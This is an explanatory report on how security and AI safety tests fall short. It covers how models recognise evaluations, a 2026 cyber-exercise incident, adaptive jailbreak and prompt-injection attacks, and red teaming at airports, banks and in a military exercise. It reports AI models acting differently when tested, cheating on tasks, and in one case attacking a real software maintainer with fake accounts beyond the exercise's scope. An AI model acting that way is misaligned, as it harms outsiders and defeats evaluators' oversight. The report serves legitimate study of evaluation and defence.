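Some of the signs that models cite don't help them tell a test from real use. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 whether a certain person was real, 12 per cent of its answers treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, even though Anthropic had released the model in June 2026. A mistake like this raises suspicion in real use as much as in a test.

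### Suspicion caused by the surroundings or by the task

Souly and colleagues distinguished suspicion caused by a test's surroundings, meaning the simulated user, tools and results, from suspicion caused by the task itself. Their tests cast a model as a research assistant inside an AI company. It had to help change or monitor an AI model, sometimes itself, and had opportunities to sabotage the work. To make the surroundings more realistic, they copied the tools and message patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. They then collected three sets of transcripts:

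| Transcripts | Task | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| AISI staff using Claude Code | Ordinary | Real |
| The same tasks, run again in the simulation | Ordinary | Simulated |
| Sabotage tests | Sensitive and high-stakes | Simulated |

The first two sets differ only in their surroundings. Souly and colleagues showed models one transcript from each and asked which was more likely to come from a test. The best model, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62 per cent of the time, and most of the others did worse than chance. But when the simulated transcript came from a sabotage test, the models could usually pick it out, and the reason they often gave was that the situation was unusually sensitive.

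A better simulation can't remove this second kind of suspicion. Before anyone relies on a model for safety research, evaluators want to know whether it would sabotage that work. Models probably seldom receive such tasks today, so a well-informed model that receives one has good reason to suspect a test. Evaluators could make the task more ordinary, but then they would no longer be testing the behaviour that worries them.

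A test result can still be valid if the task itself made the model suspect a test. If companies later assign such tasks for real, the model should be just as suspicious and behave as it did in the test, as with screeners who are tested constantly. But if later models learn that these requests are usually genuine, they would become less suspicious in real use, and the old results would no longer apply.

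There is a little evidence that behaviour carries over from the tests to real use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with safety research in the tests, and it twice refused to help AISI's staff with their actual research, once when asked to tidy up the text of the test scenarios. Two refusals are too few to establish a rate. The real transcripts also came only from AISI's own staff using one model, so the simulation might be easier to tell apart from other people's work.

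### Measuring awareness

The most common way to measure awareness is to search the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36 per cent of Souly and colleagues' scenarios when it could reason first, and the preview of Opus 4.5 did so in 17 per cent. The models often raised the possibility, carried on, and later reasoned confidently as if the job were real, so a mention doesn't prove that a model believed it was being tested. The method also requires access to the reasoning. GPT-5 scored zero, but AISI couldn't see its reasoning.

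A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it. In the hacking exercises, Mythos 5 wrote that it might be in an alignment evaluation in only 2 per cent of runs. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it answered that it was a test of alignment 45 per cent of the time.

The second method is to ask the model whether a transcript is a test, or to have it sort test transcripts from real ones. This measures whether the model can recognise a test when asked, but it may be less likely to do so while working on a task. The question can prompt a suspicion the model didn't have, and seeing a real transcript alongside a test makes the test easier to spot. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats unprompted statements as a lower bound on awareness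 and sorting as probably closer to an upper bound. Sorting can still miss awareness if the model answers untruthfully.

The third method is to train a probe, a small classifier, on a model's internal activity, using examples labelled as tests or real use. A probe can detect that the model recognises a test even when the model's output never mentions it. But the probe may only have learned to tell the two sets of examples apart by style, and even a good probe doesn't show that the model acts on what the probe detects.

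Anthropic has tried to connect internal signs of awareness to behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each test transcript, and a judge scores how much awareness of being tested shaped a choice the model made. The score reached the threshold in 43 per cent of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't correct the safety results for awareness.

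| Model | What evaluators counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mentioned a possible test | 36% | Souly and colleagues |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Considered an alignment test in its reasoning | 2% | Järviniemi and colleagues |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Identified an alignment test when asked | 45% | Järviniemi and colleagues |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Internal awareness shaped a choice | 43% | cheema |

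These figures come from different tests, so they don't show a trend. The highest recent figure is from UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level within months. The lab Neo Research found that models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could tell when they were under evaluation, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

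If wondering whether a situation is a test counted as recognising it, λ would be 0.96, and the results would provide very little information about p. Suppose a model behaved acceptably in 97 per cent of such tests. The minimum value of p would be (0.97 − 0.96)/(1 − 0.96), or 25 per cent. Out of 100 tests, the model could have behaved well in all 96 that it recognised and in only one of the other four. The real λ is probably lower, because wondering about a test is weaker than recognising one, but nobody knows how much lower.

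### Does suspicion make models safer?

In SayDo, the three open-weight models (whose internal parameters anyone can download) acted unsafely less often in episodes where their reasoning suggested that they suspected a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, acted unsafely in 24 per cent of those episodes and 39 per cent of the rest.

Some of DeepSeek's gap may come from the setting. In episodes where Alt could see the reasoning, that reasoning showed suspicion in 19 per cent of those that called for a single answer and 6 per cent of those in which the model controlled a robot step by step. DeepSeek was also far safer when it gave a single answer. It chose the unsafe action 2 per cent of the time when a user asked in a chat what an imagined robot should do, and 80 per cent when it ran a simulated robot arm.

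Suppose DeepSeek acted unsafely in 20 per cent of single answers and 70 per cent of step-by-step episodes, whether or not it suspected a test. If single answers made up 90 per cent of the suspicious episodes and 60 per cent of the rest, DeepSeek would act unsafely in 25 per cent of the suspicious episodes and 40 per cent of the rest. These invented numbers nearly reproduce the reported gap, even though suspicion has no effect in the example. Comparing suspicious and unsuspicious episodes within each setting would be a fairer test.

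An experiment that changes only what the model is told avoids this problem. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, used a task designed to elicit cheating and added a line to the instructions saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34 to 7 per cent. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it tentative. Fable 5.2 almost never cheated on most of peralice's other traps, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system, which suggests that it behaves better when it recognises that a task is a trap.

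Other studies found that models behave worse in tests. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) used a probe to score how much each prompt looked like a test, then had a language model rewrite the prompts to look more like real use. The tested models gave fewer deceptive answers to the rewritten prompts. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) studied long tasks in which a model meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models handled these situations less well in tests than in comparable real use.

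Hsu and Arnesen then found that telling the models only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them what the evaluation measured improved the results substantially, while telling them the wrong purpose made the results substantially worse. The gap between tests and real use was also largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

A model that thinks it is in a test of obedience or problem-solving may push past a warning to finish the job, while one that thinks it is in a safety test may stop. In SayDo, for example, an operator told DeepSeek to combine two bottles, which turned out to hold bleach and hydrochloric acid. DeepSeek reasoned that this was a simulated test and that refusing might be correct, but it guessed that the evaluator wanted it to combine them, and it did so.

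The same idea explains how both sets of results can be right. peralice added a line saying that the benchmark measured behaviour, which hints at its purpose, whereas Hsu and Arnesen stated only that a test was under way. Rewriting a prompt can also affect more than the model's suspicion that it is being tested. A prompt that resembles a game or fiction may lead a model to play a deceptive character, and the rewritten version may no longer do so.

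The formula for the error can take account of this by splitting recognition in two. Let λ₁ be the share of tests in which the model suspects that someone is checking its conduct, and q₁ the share of those in which it behaves acceptably. Let λ₂ and q₂ be the same for tests it takes to be a harmless exercise. Then:

R − p = λ₁(q₁ − p) + λ₂(q₂ − p)

Suppose that p is 80 per cent, q₁ is 95 per cent and q₂ is 65 per cent. If each kind of suspicion occurs in 30 per cent of tests, the two errors cancel out and the measured rate is correct at 80 per cent, even though the model recognised most of the tests. If a later version guesses the purpose better, so that λ₁ rises to 50 per cent and λ₂ falls to 10 per cent, the measured rate rises to 86 per cent and the model looks safer, although it behaves no better in real use.

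### The cyber test of July 2026

UK AISI tests how well models can hack with an exercise in which they must retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had given the models internet access to mirror the tools an attacker would have, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The exercise also ran with Anthropic's cyber safeguards turned off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in July 2026, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

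In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. It created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code, and tried to trick other AI programming assistants into helping. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and found that the attack had caused no real-world harm.

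During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as though they were part of the exercise. To test whether this mistaken belief had caused the attack, Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the run from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code. In long tasks, a model periodically summarises its progress and continues from the summary. The researchers corrected misleading wording in Mythos 5's summary, then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. A simulator with no internet access supplied the results of the model's actions.

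They started Mythos 5 from each edited summary and either let it continue for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer. With about four additions to the summary, it usually said when asked that an attack would be out of scope and harmful. But when allowed to continue, it carried on with the attack in every run they observed, even with all 16 additions. When they then added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

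Correcting the mistaken belief should have made the attack less common if the belief had been causing it. Järviniemi and colleagues think that the model was instead reasoning towards whatever conclusion let it finish the task. They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument in models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, all of which supported the conclusion that the situation was a simulation. The most common in Mythos 5's answers, at 90 per cent, was that the project contained instructions for an AI programming assistant, though many human programmers use one.

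The replays don't establish what Mythos 5 believed during the original run. A direct question may prompt a more careful judgement than the model makes while working, and the replays were also simulations, which the model might have recognised. Most of the other models also said, when asked, that the attack would harm real people, and then continued it. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception and never continued, but its reasoning also showed more awareness that it might be in an alignment test.

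The researchers then wrote 100 new simulated scenarios to see how common the behaviour was. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason given in runs where it did not.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
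| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 might have attacked if the obstacles had been smaller. But Anthropic's models after Mythos 5, including Opus 5.5, attacked far less and were much more likely to suspect an alignment test, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether they had become safer or better at recognising the test. GPT-6 Astra's 32 per cent could be too high, because a model that thinks its tool results are fake may attack more freely than it would on the real internet.

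Models also make the reverse mistake and take real systems for simulated ones. In four other incidents, Claude models had instructions saying they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet, and they broke into outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) traces all four to exercises built by the same partner. OpenAI has found signs that models suspected a simulation in 0.76 per cent of its internal use, where the work was real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even if the model said that nothing was real.

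AISI's experience also shows that realistic tests can put outsiders at risk. It has since tightened its controls on internet access and begun monitoring tests as they run. Limiting internet access reduces the risk, but it gives the model one more clue that it is being tested.

### Starting from real conversations

Instead of inventing a convincing user, an evaluator can start from what users have already written. OpenAI's method, deployment simulation, does this in five steps, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*:

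1. Draw a random sample of users' messages to the current model, after removing identifying details. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix the instructions for the grader, a language model that labels misbehaviour, and count how often each kind occurs. That rate is the forecast.
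5. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

Williams and colleagues tried this on four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. In these tests, the models showed about as much awareness of being evaluated as in real use, and far less than in ordinary tests. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84 per cent of the time. For the types where a comparison was possible, it was right 92 per cent of the time, against 54 per cent for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

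It predicted exact rates less well. For GPT-5.4, it did no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's, partly because many rates hardly changed. Its largest error was for a form of cheating that it predicted in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies but that occurred in 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real conditions, such as tools that behaved differently. They estimate that if the simulation had matched real conditions perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

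Deployment simulation can't replace tests of rare and dangerous situations, because it covers only what users have already asked for. If a model misbehaves once in a million replies, a sample of 100,000 will contain no example of it about nine times out of ten. The method also generates only one reply at a time, while an attack like Mythos 5's takes many steps. Evaluators without access to OpenAI's records can use public collections of conversations, which gave weaker but useful forecasts.

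### Making an invented scenario more convincing

For rare situations, evaluators still have to write the scenario, but they can make the simulator's actions more realistic. A realism filter uses a model to check each action the simulator proposes and reject those that look artificial. Ahlqvist and colleagues used more computation per action. Their simulator drafts four versions of each action. A copy of the tested model criticises each draft and says how to make it look more like real use, and the simulator revises it. The copy then picks the more convincing of the old and new versions. After two rounds, a knockout tournament narrows the four remaining versions to one, which is used in the test.

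For programming tests, Ahlqvist and colleagues also built a scaffold that runs the model inside the software that real users have, such as Claude Code. The model then sees real instructions and tool descriptions, but the simulator still generates fake results for the model's commands.

The researchers measured the improvement by having each model compare a test transcript with a real one and counting how often it judged the test more realistic. A test that the model couldn't tell from real use would score 50 per cent.

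| Tested model | All scenarios: ordinary simulator | All scenarios: extra computation | Programming: ordinary simulator | Programming: scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Using both techniques on programming tests worked better than using either alone. With only one in place, most of these models could still pick out the test more than nine times out of ten. But they had a real transcript to compare it with and were explicitly asked to choose, so they would probably recognise fewer tests while working.

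Making a test more realistic can also move it away from its purpose. The copy of GPT-5.5 took the test's aim into account in only about 9 per cent of its criticisms, compared with 49 per cent for Opus 4.8, and its suggestions often moved the scenario towards something harmless. Ahlqvist and colleagues still found the improvement in realism when they counted only the scenarios that had kept to the test's purpose.

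The more realistic tests also found different faults. GPT-5.5 misbehaved less in them, because much of its earlier misbehaviour consisted of drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, that it took in contrived scenarios. In those scenarios, the wrongdoing was documented, the model was bluntly ordered to stand down and it had nobody else to contact. Sonnet 4.6 misbehaved more. It had refused openly harmful requests in the ordinary tests but often complied when the harm was a small part of routine work.

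Ahlqvist and colleagues compared refining every action with letting the simulator run for 235 turns instead of 30 and try several approaches, which cost about the same. The long runs produced worse behaviour from the models, but even their most realistic attempts on Sonnet 4.6 passed for real use only 18 per cent of the time, against 28 per cent for the refined tests. The researchers recommend the long runs for finding as much misbehaviour as possible in today's models, and the refined tests where evaluators worry that a model is behaving well only because it has recognised the test.

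## Why the tester must try as hard as a real attacker

Even if no screener ever recognises a tester, the reported detection rate is accurate only for attackers who resemble the testers. If unsuspecting screeners catch 80 per cent of crudely hidden devices and 30 per cent of well-hidden ones, a secret test that uses only crude devices will give a detection rate of 80 per cent. A real attacker has something to gain from success, and can choose where to strike, prepare for months, try again after failing and learn from how the defence responds. Testers often lack several of these advantages.

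### Choosing where to attack

A real attacker can look for the weakest point, while a tester usually follows a plan that somebody else drew up. In TSA's expedited lanes, for example, passengers whom TSA considers low-risk walk through a metal detector without taking off their shoes, belts or light jackets, and they leave their laptops in their bags. TSA's 2016 risk assessment included attacks on these lanes with explosives carried on the body and in bags. GAO found that only one of Security Operations' 30 planned scenarios used an expedited lane. That scenario involved an unassembled explosive in a carry-on bag, so the plan included no test of a device carried through these lanes on the body.

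Officials at Security Operations wanted their tests to cover the whole range of screening procedures. They concentrated on steps they thought screeners often missed, such as pat-downs, and took ideas from earlier results, press reports and requests from TSA's leaders. This is a sensible way to find out what screeners need to practise, but a poor way to estimate the chance of stopping an attacker who has studied the airport. If screeners catch 70 per cent of attacks in each of 29 scenarios and 20 per cent in the thirtieth, the average is about 68 per cent, but an attacker who knows about the weak spot will be caught only 20 per cent of the time.

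The average would be about right for an attacker who chose blindly. A terrorist might also be unable to use an expedited lane, because TSA vets the people who enrol. An owner who can't tell how much attackers know could report the lowest rate alongside the average. But the lowest of 30 measured rates is probably low partly by chance, so that scenario needs retesting before anyone relies on the figure.

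TSA's Inspection office chose its scenarios differently. Its staff worked with intelligence agencies to learn about current threats, and they tested only attacks that would kill people if they were real. They also read the risk assessments, but found them sometimes vague about the type of device and where an attacker would put it. They generally didn't test weaknesses that TSA already understood well. That left more tests for finding new problems, but a terrorist has no reason to avoid known weaknesses. Inspection's detection rates may therefore be higher than the rate a well-informed attacker would face.

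### Preparation and time

European bank tests give the testers much more time to prepare. Under the ECB's framework, TIBER-EU, a bank hires an outside firm to gather threat intelligence, meaning information about who is likely to attack it and how. The firm also studies the bank as an attacker would, looking for staff passwords, vulnerable software, web addresses that resemble the bank's own, and revealing posts by employees. This research typically takes four to six weeks, and the testers then spend another two or three weeks turning the chosen scenarios into a plan. Together, the scenarios must threaten the availability of a service, the accuracy of data and the confidentiality of information.

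Testers who only imitate known criminals may miss new methods. The ECB therefore lets testers depart from the intelligence in one of the three scenarios, called scenario-X, and use methods that experts expect but nobody has yet seen. It also tells them not to treat any scenario as a script and, if they meet an obstacle, to look for another way to the target, as an advanced attacker would.

The 12-week minimum for the attack allows about four weeks per scenario if the testers run three in sequence, although they may also run them in parallel. The ECB acknowledges that real attackers may have months to prepare and can ignore the legal and ethical limits that bind testers.

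Suppose testers have a 5 per cent chance of getting into the bank's network each week. After four weeks, they would still be outside 81 per cent of the time. An equally skilled criminal who kept trying for a year would get in 93 per cent of the time. A failed four-week attack is therefore weak evidence that the bank could keep out a patient attacker. The yearly figure is only a rough guide, because the weekly chance might fall once an attacker has tried the easy routes, or rise as the attacker learns more about the bank.

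### Reading a result after a leg-up

The ECB partly makes up for the testers' lack of time by allowing leg-ups, such as access to the internal network for testers who are stuck outside it. The testers list in their plan the leg-ups they expect to need, so that the control team can prepare them without alerting the blue team. The control team and the test manager, an official who oversees the test for the authorities, must approve each leg-up, and the testers' final report must list them all. A leg-up shouldn't hand over the target itself or switch off a security control.

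A leg-up changes what a test measures. Suppose testers spend four weeks failing to get in, receive an employee's account, and reach the payments system five days later. The accurate finding is that an attacker with an employee's account could reach the payments system, and that these testers couldn't obtain such an account in four weeks. Leaving out either part would make the bank look weaker or stronger than it is.

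The overall risk is the chance of getting an account multiplied by the chance of reaching the system with it. If the bank's experts put the first at 30 per cent a year and the second at 80 per cent, the yearly risk is 24 per cent. The attack after the leg-up provides evidence only for the second estimate, and a single success is far too little to fix it at 80 per cent.

It also matters whether the testers needed a leg-up because they ran out of time or because the blue team stopped them. If an employee reported their fake email and the security staff blocked it, the bank defeated that attempt, and the result should still count as a catch after the testers resume from inside. If the testers ran out of time, the bank has shown only that it can withstand a short attack.

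A leg-up can also make the blue team look worse than it is. A criminal who tricks an employee into giving up a password has to send messages or make calls that someone might report. Testers who get the account from the control team leave no such traces, so the blue team has one fewer chance to notice them. Refusing a leg-up would still be worse in most tests, because nobody would learn whether the bank's inner defences work.

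### Millennium Challenge 2002

Organisers find it hard to let a red team adapt, because a red team that reacts freely can wreck the rest of the exercise. This happened in Millennium Challenge 2002, a $250 million US military exercise simulating a war in 2007. According to Zenko's *Millennium Challenge* (2015), a blue team of 350 people commanded the US side, and Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led a red team of 90 that played a hostile Gulf state. General Buck Kernan, whose command ran the exercise, said beforehand that it would be "free play" and that the red team could win.

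When the blue team issued an ultimatum, Van Riper attacked first. Zenko reports that the red team sank 19 simulated ships, including an aircraft carrier, in five or ten minutes. Kernan had the fleet restored. Van Riper writes in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002) that the organisers accepted the loss of four ships, a number they had based on how many the blue team needed to continue. According to the National Security Archive (2024), the Pentagon took 11 years, with reviews by five agencies, to release part of his report.

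Van Riper graded each restriction by how much it would distort the exercise's conclusions. He thought one-sided simulated news coverage did little harm. He objected most strongly to the restrictions imposed from 29 July, when the exercise director began giving orders directly to his chief of staff. After that, Van Riper wrote, the blue team no longer faced a "thinking and adaptive" enemy. The organisers told the red team which air defences to expose and scripted the surrender of its forces on two islands. When the blue team couldn't find the red commander, the organisers scripted his whereabouts until his planned death on 9 August. They also refused to let Van Riper use chemical weapons because they said this didn't suit his character's mindset.

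Other restrictions were in place before the attack. The red team wasn't allowed to disrupt the arrival of US forces before the exercise began, and it couldn't start major attacks at night because there weren't enough staff to run the simulation around the clock. Meanwhile, by Van Riper's count, the blue team fired 67 more missile interceptors than it could have owned in 2007.

Kernan defended the exercise at a Pentagon briefing, recorded in *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He said it was primarily an experiment with new concepts, and that the red team was free to think but "not unconstrained". Real troops and ships took part alongside the simulated ones, and the services needed some of them for operations elsewhere. Zenko adds that the troops were available for a live landing only during a 36-hour window. If the organisers had waited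 for the blue team to fight its way ashore, the landing might never have happened.

The official record supports Van Riper's claim that the outcome was scripted. U.S. Joint Forces Command, Kernan's organisation, called the exercise its most realistic assessment of its concepts to date. But in its final report, which Zenko quotes, it also admitted that "the end state was scripted" and that this ensured a blue victory. Van Riper was not a neutral witness. He had distrusted the new concepts from the start and wanted to expose their faults, which also made him a well-motivated attacker. The blue commander, B. B. Bell, thought Van Riper had done exactly what a red team should do.

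Kernan's defence works for some of the results. An exercise without a free-thinking enemy can show whether a commander can plan a landing from an aircraft, but not whether a new style of warfare would defeat such an enemy. Zenko reports that officials told the press that all 11 major concepts had been validated, although Kernan said at the briefing that only two of the four primary concepts were ready to go forward. An outside panel from the Defense Science Board, which reviewed the results but not the design, was also unconvinced by some of them. Its *Phase I Report of the DSB Task Force on Joint Experimentation* (2003) says it was unclear how far the exercise had included enemy attempts to keep US forces out of the region, and calls for "aggressive and competent Red Teams" at every step of developing a concept.

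Restoring the fleet was, in effect, a leg-up for the defenders, and it could have been just as legitimate as one for the attackers. The participants would have learned little more in the remaining weeks if the fleet had stayed sunk. But the organisers needed to record the first battle as a loss and present all later results as what might have happened if the fleet had survived.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks on AI

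In AI, researchers can measure more directly how much adapting helps an attacker, because they can run different attackers against the same defence. Developers often test safeguards with a fixed list of known attacks. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) points out that these prompts never change in response to the defence, while a real attacker can read each reply and learn where the defence fails.

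*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) studied 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get a model to break its developer's rules. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as an email. The researchers mostly used automated attackers that proposed an attack, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt. They chose the method they thought most likely to beat each defence, gave it plenty of computing power and checked the successful attacks by hand.

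Nasr and colleagues broke most of the defences they tested more than 90 per cent of the time, although most of the developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Against two of the defences, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time and adaptive attacks more than 95 per cent. Against a third, the success rate rose from 2 per cent with fixed attacks to 96 per cent with adaptive ones. PIGuard, a filter that was among the more resistant defences, let through 71 per cent of attacks. Another defence, MELON, failed 76 per cent of the time against an attacker who didn't know how it worked and 95 per cent against one who did.

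These gaps don't isolate the effect of adaptation, because the adaptive attackers also had more computing power than many earlier testers. They could also see the confidence scores of the filters they attacked, which an outsider might not be able to see. The rates for different defences come from different sets of tasks, so they don't show which defence is best. A test with a fixed list of attacks still gives a fair idea of how a safeguard would do against people who copy old attacks from the internet, and Nasr and colleagues agree that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. But such a test gives almost no idea of how the safeguard would do against anyone more determined.

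### Competitions with prizes

A salaried tester usually earns the same whether or not an attack succeeds. Public competitions reward success and attract people with many different ideas. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) describes one that targeted 22 AI agents (models that can use tools and take actions) in 44 realistic scenarios. It ran for about a month and drew nearly 2,000 participants, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*. Gray Swan, a company that runs such contests, lists winnings of about $2,500 to $9,300 for leading attackers in a challenge it held with UK AISI.

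Participants made 1.8 million attempts against the agents, and about 62,000 of them (3.4 per cent) succeeded. Each participant averaged about 900 attempts and 31 successes, and every agent failed at least once, so the low success rate does not mean that the agents were about 97 per cent secure. The rate per attempt means little unless readers know how many attempts an attacker can make.

The organisers then built a test set from the attacks they had collected. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that these attacks succeeded nearly 100 per cent of the time across all the agents. The rate is this high partly because the set draws on attacks that had already worked. The set is also now a fixed list, so it will become less informative as developers train their models to resist those attacks. In the competition, an agent's resistance to attack had little relation to its general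 capability, so developers can't assume that a more capable model will be harder to attack.

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition, with more than 500 participants. In a selected group of scenarios, automated search succeeded in 69 per cent of cases, while at least one human participant succeeded in every case. Even if each of 500 people had only a 1 per cent chance of breaking a defence, at least one of them would succeed more than 99 per cent of the time. The result therefore shows that a large group of motivated people will find a weakness, but not that a typical attacker would. The group's success still matters if the first person to find a weakness can share it with everyone else.

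*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from CAISI, a US government centre for AI standards, also recommends competitions for assessing security under pressure. But contestants can be more persistent than criminals because they risk so little by failing. A company might close a real attacker's account long before the nine-hundredth attempt, although some attackers would open new ones. If organisers pay for each success, contestants may also collect many easy ones instead of working on the difficult attack that worries the owner most.

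### What role players cannot reproduce

Some airports have behaviour-detection officers, who watch passengers for signs of stress or deception. A tester with a fake bomb has little to fear. If a real bomber would be visibly nervous and the tester is calm, the officers miss the tester because they lack a cue they would have had in a real attack. The tester's lack of real intent then makes the defence look worse than it is.

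Suppose officers would pick out 20 per cent of real attackers from their behaviour and screeners would catch 30 per cent of the rest, so that together they would stop 44 per cent. If the officers never pick out calm role players, a test using them would give a rate of 30 per cent, 14 points too low. If half of real attackers were as calm as the role players, the true rate would be 37 per cent and the test result would be 7 points too low.

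There might also be no error. It is disputed whether officers can identify attackers this way, and a committed or well-trained attacker may feel calm, while some testers are nervous about being caught or about carrying a realistic weapon past armed police. An airport could give testers something to lose by paying a bonus for getting through, but that wouldn't reproduce the fear of prison or death. It would be more honest to score the officers separately and say that tests with role players can't measure how well officers detect real intent. A test can still measure whether officers respond as they should after somebody raises a concern.

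The limits on role players can also make a defence look better than it is. Bank testers can't blackmail a clerk or threaten the clerk's family. The ECB requires their plan to state which methods are forbidden, including the ethical limits on deceiving staff. If the bank's weakest point is an employee who would give in to threats, a lawful test will probably miss it. A leg-up can help by giving the testers that employee's access, but it won't show how easily a criminal could get it.

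### Would an unlimited attacker always win?

A common objection to demanding a stronger red team is that every defence fails eventually. If the testers have unlimited time, money and help, they are sure to succeed, and the owner learns only that nothing is perfectly secure.

Nasr and colleagues reject limits on the attacker's computing power because they want to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. They point out that good encryption meets this standard, since breaking it would take more computing power than anyone has. They argue that nobody should call a defence secure in that sense if a group of ordinary processors can beat it in 24 hours. This is a good argument when a developer has claimed that a defence stops determined attackers. It is less helpful to an owner choosing between two imperfect defences, who needs to know which is harder to break.

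Suppose that each attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of beating defence A and a 1 in 10,000 chance of beating defence B. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is:

| Attempts | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 10% |
| 100,000 | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |

With 10 attempts, both defences would usually survive, and a tester could easily conclude that both are good. With 100,000, both would almost certainly fail. Only the middle row clearly shows that B is much better. Real attempts aren't independent, since an adaptive attacker learns from each failure, but a result still means little unless the reader knows how much effort the tester made.

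The objection is therefore right when testers report only that the red team won, but it doesn't justify a weak attack. Testers can set the level of effort in advance and publish it with the result. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) does this for AI agents that browse the web. One of its attackers doesn't know the defence and uses the same material every time. Another gets up to 10 rounds against the defended agent and can see how it responds. A third reuses material developed against a different agent and gets no practice on the target. Readers can see what resources each attacker had, and another team could repeat the test with 100 rounds.

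A limit on effort can also hide a weakness if the tester sets it too low. Ten rounds is far fewer than the roughly 900 attempts the average contestant made. The owner should base the limit on how long the attackers it expects to face would keep trying. It should also record when each success came, so that readers can see what a smaller budget would have found. The number of attempts isn't enough, because an expert may achieve more with 10 than a beginner with 1,000. The report should also state the testers' skill, what they knew about the defence, what feedback they received and any leg-ups.

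## Who chooses, employs and pays the testers

Testers who can mount a determined attack may still hold back if the people they are testing control something the testers want. This control takes five forms: the tested party may manage the testers, pay them, select them, decide what they know about the target, or decide what they can publish. Testers can be independent in some of these ways but not others, and each kind of dependence can change a result even if everybody is honest.

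### Five kinds of dependence

Whom the testers report to matters most when a result is borderline. For example, a guard may challenge an intruder but accept a weak excuse, then mention the encounter to a colleague ten minutes later. If 100 tests produce 40 clear catches, 40 clear misses and 20 cases like this, a tester who reports to the head of the guards may count all 20 as catches, while one who reports to an outside inspector may count them as misses. The first would report a detection rate of 60 per cent and the second 40 per cent, and both could defend their decision.

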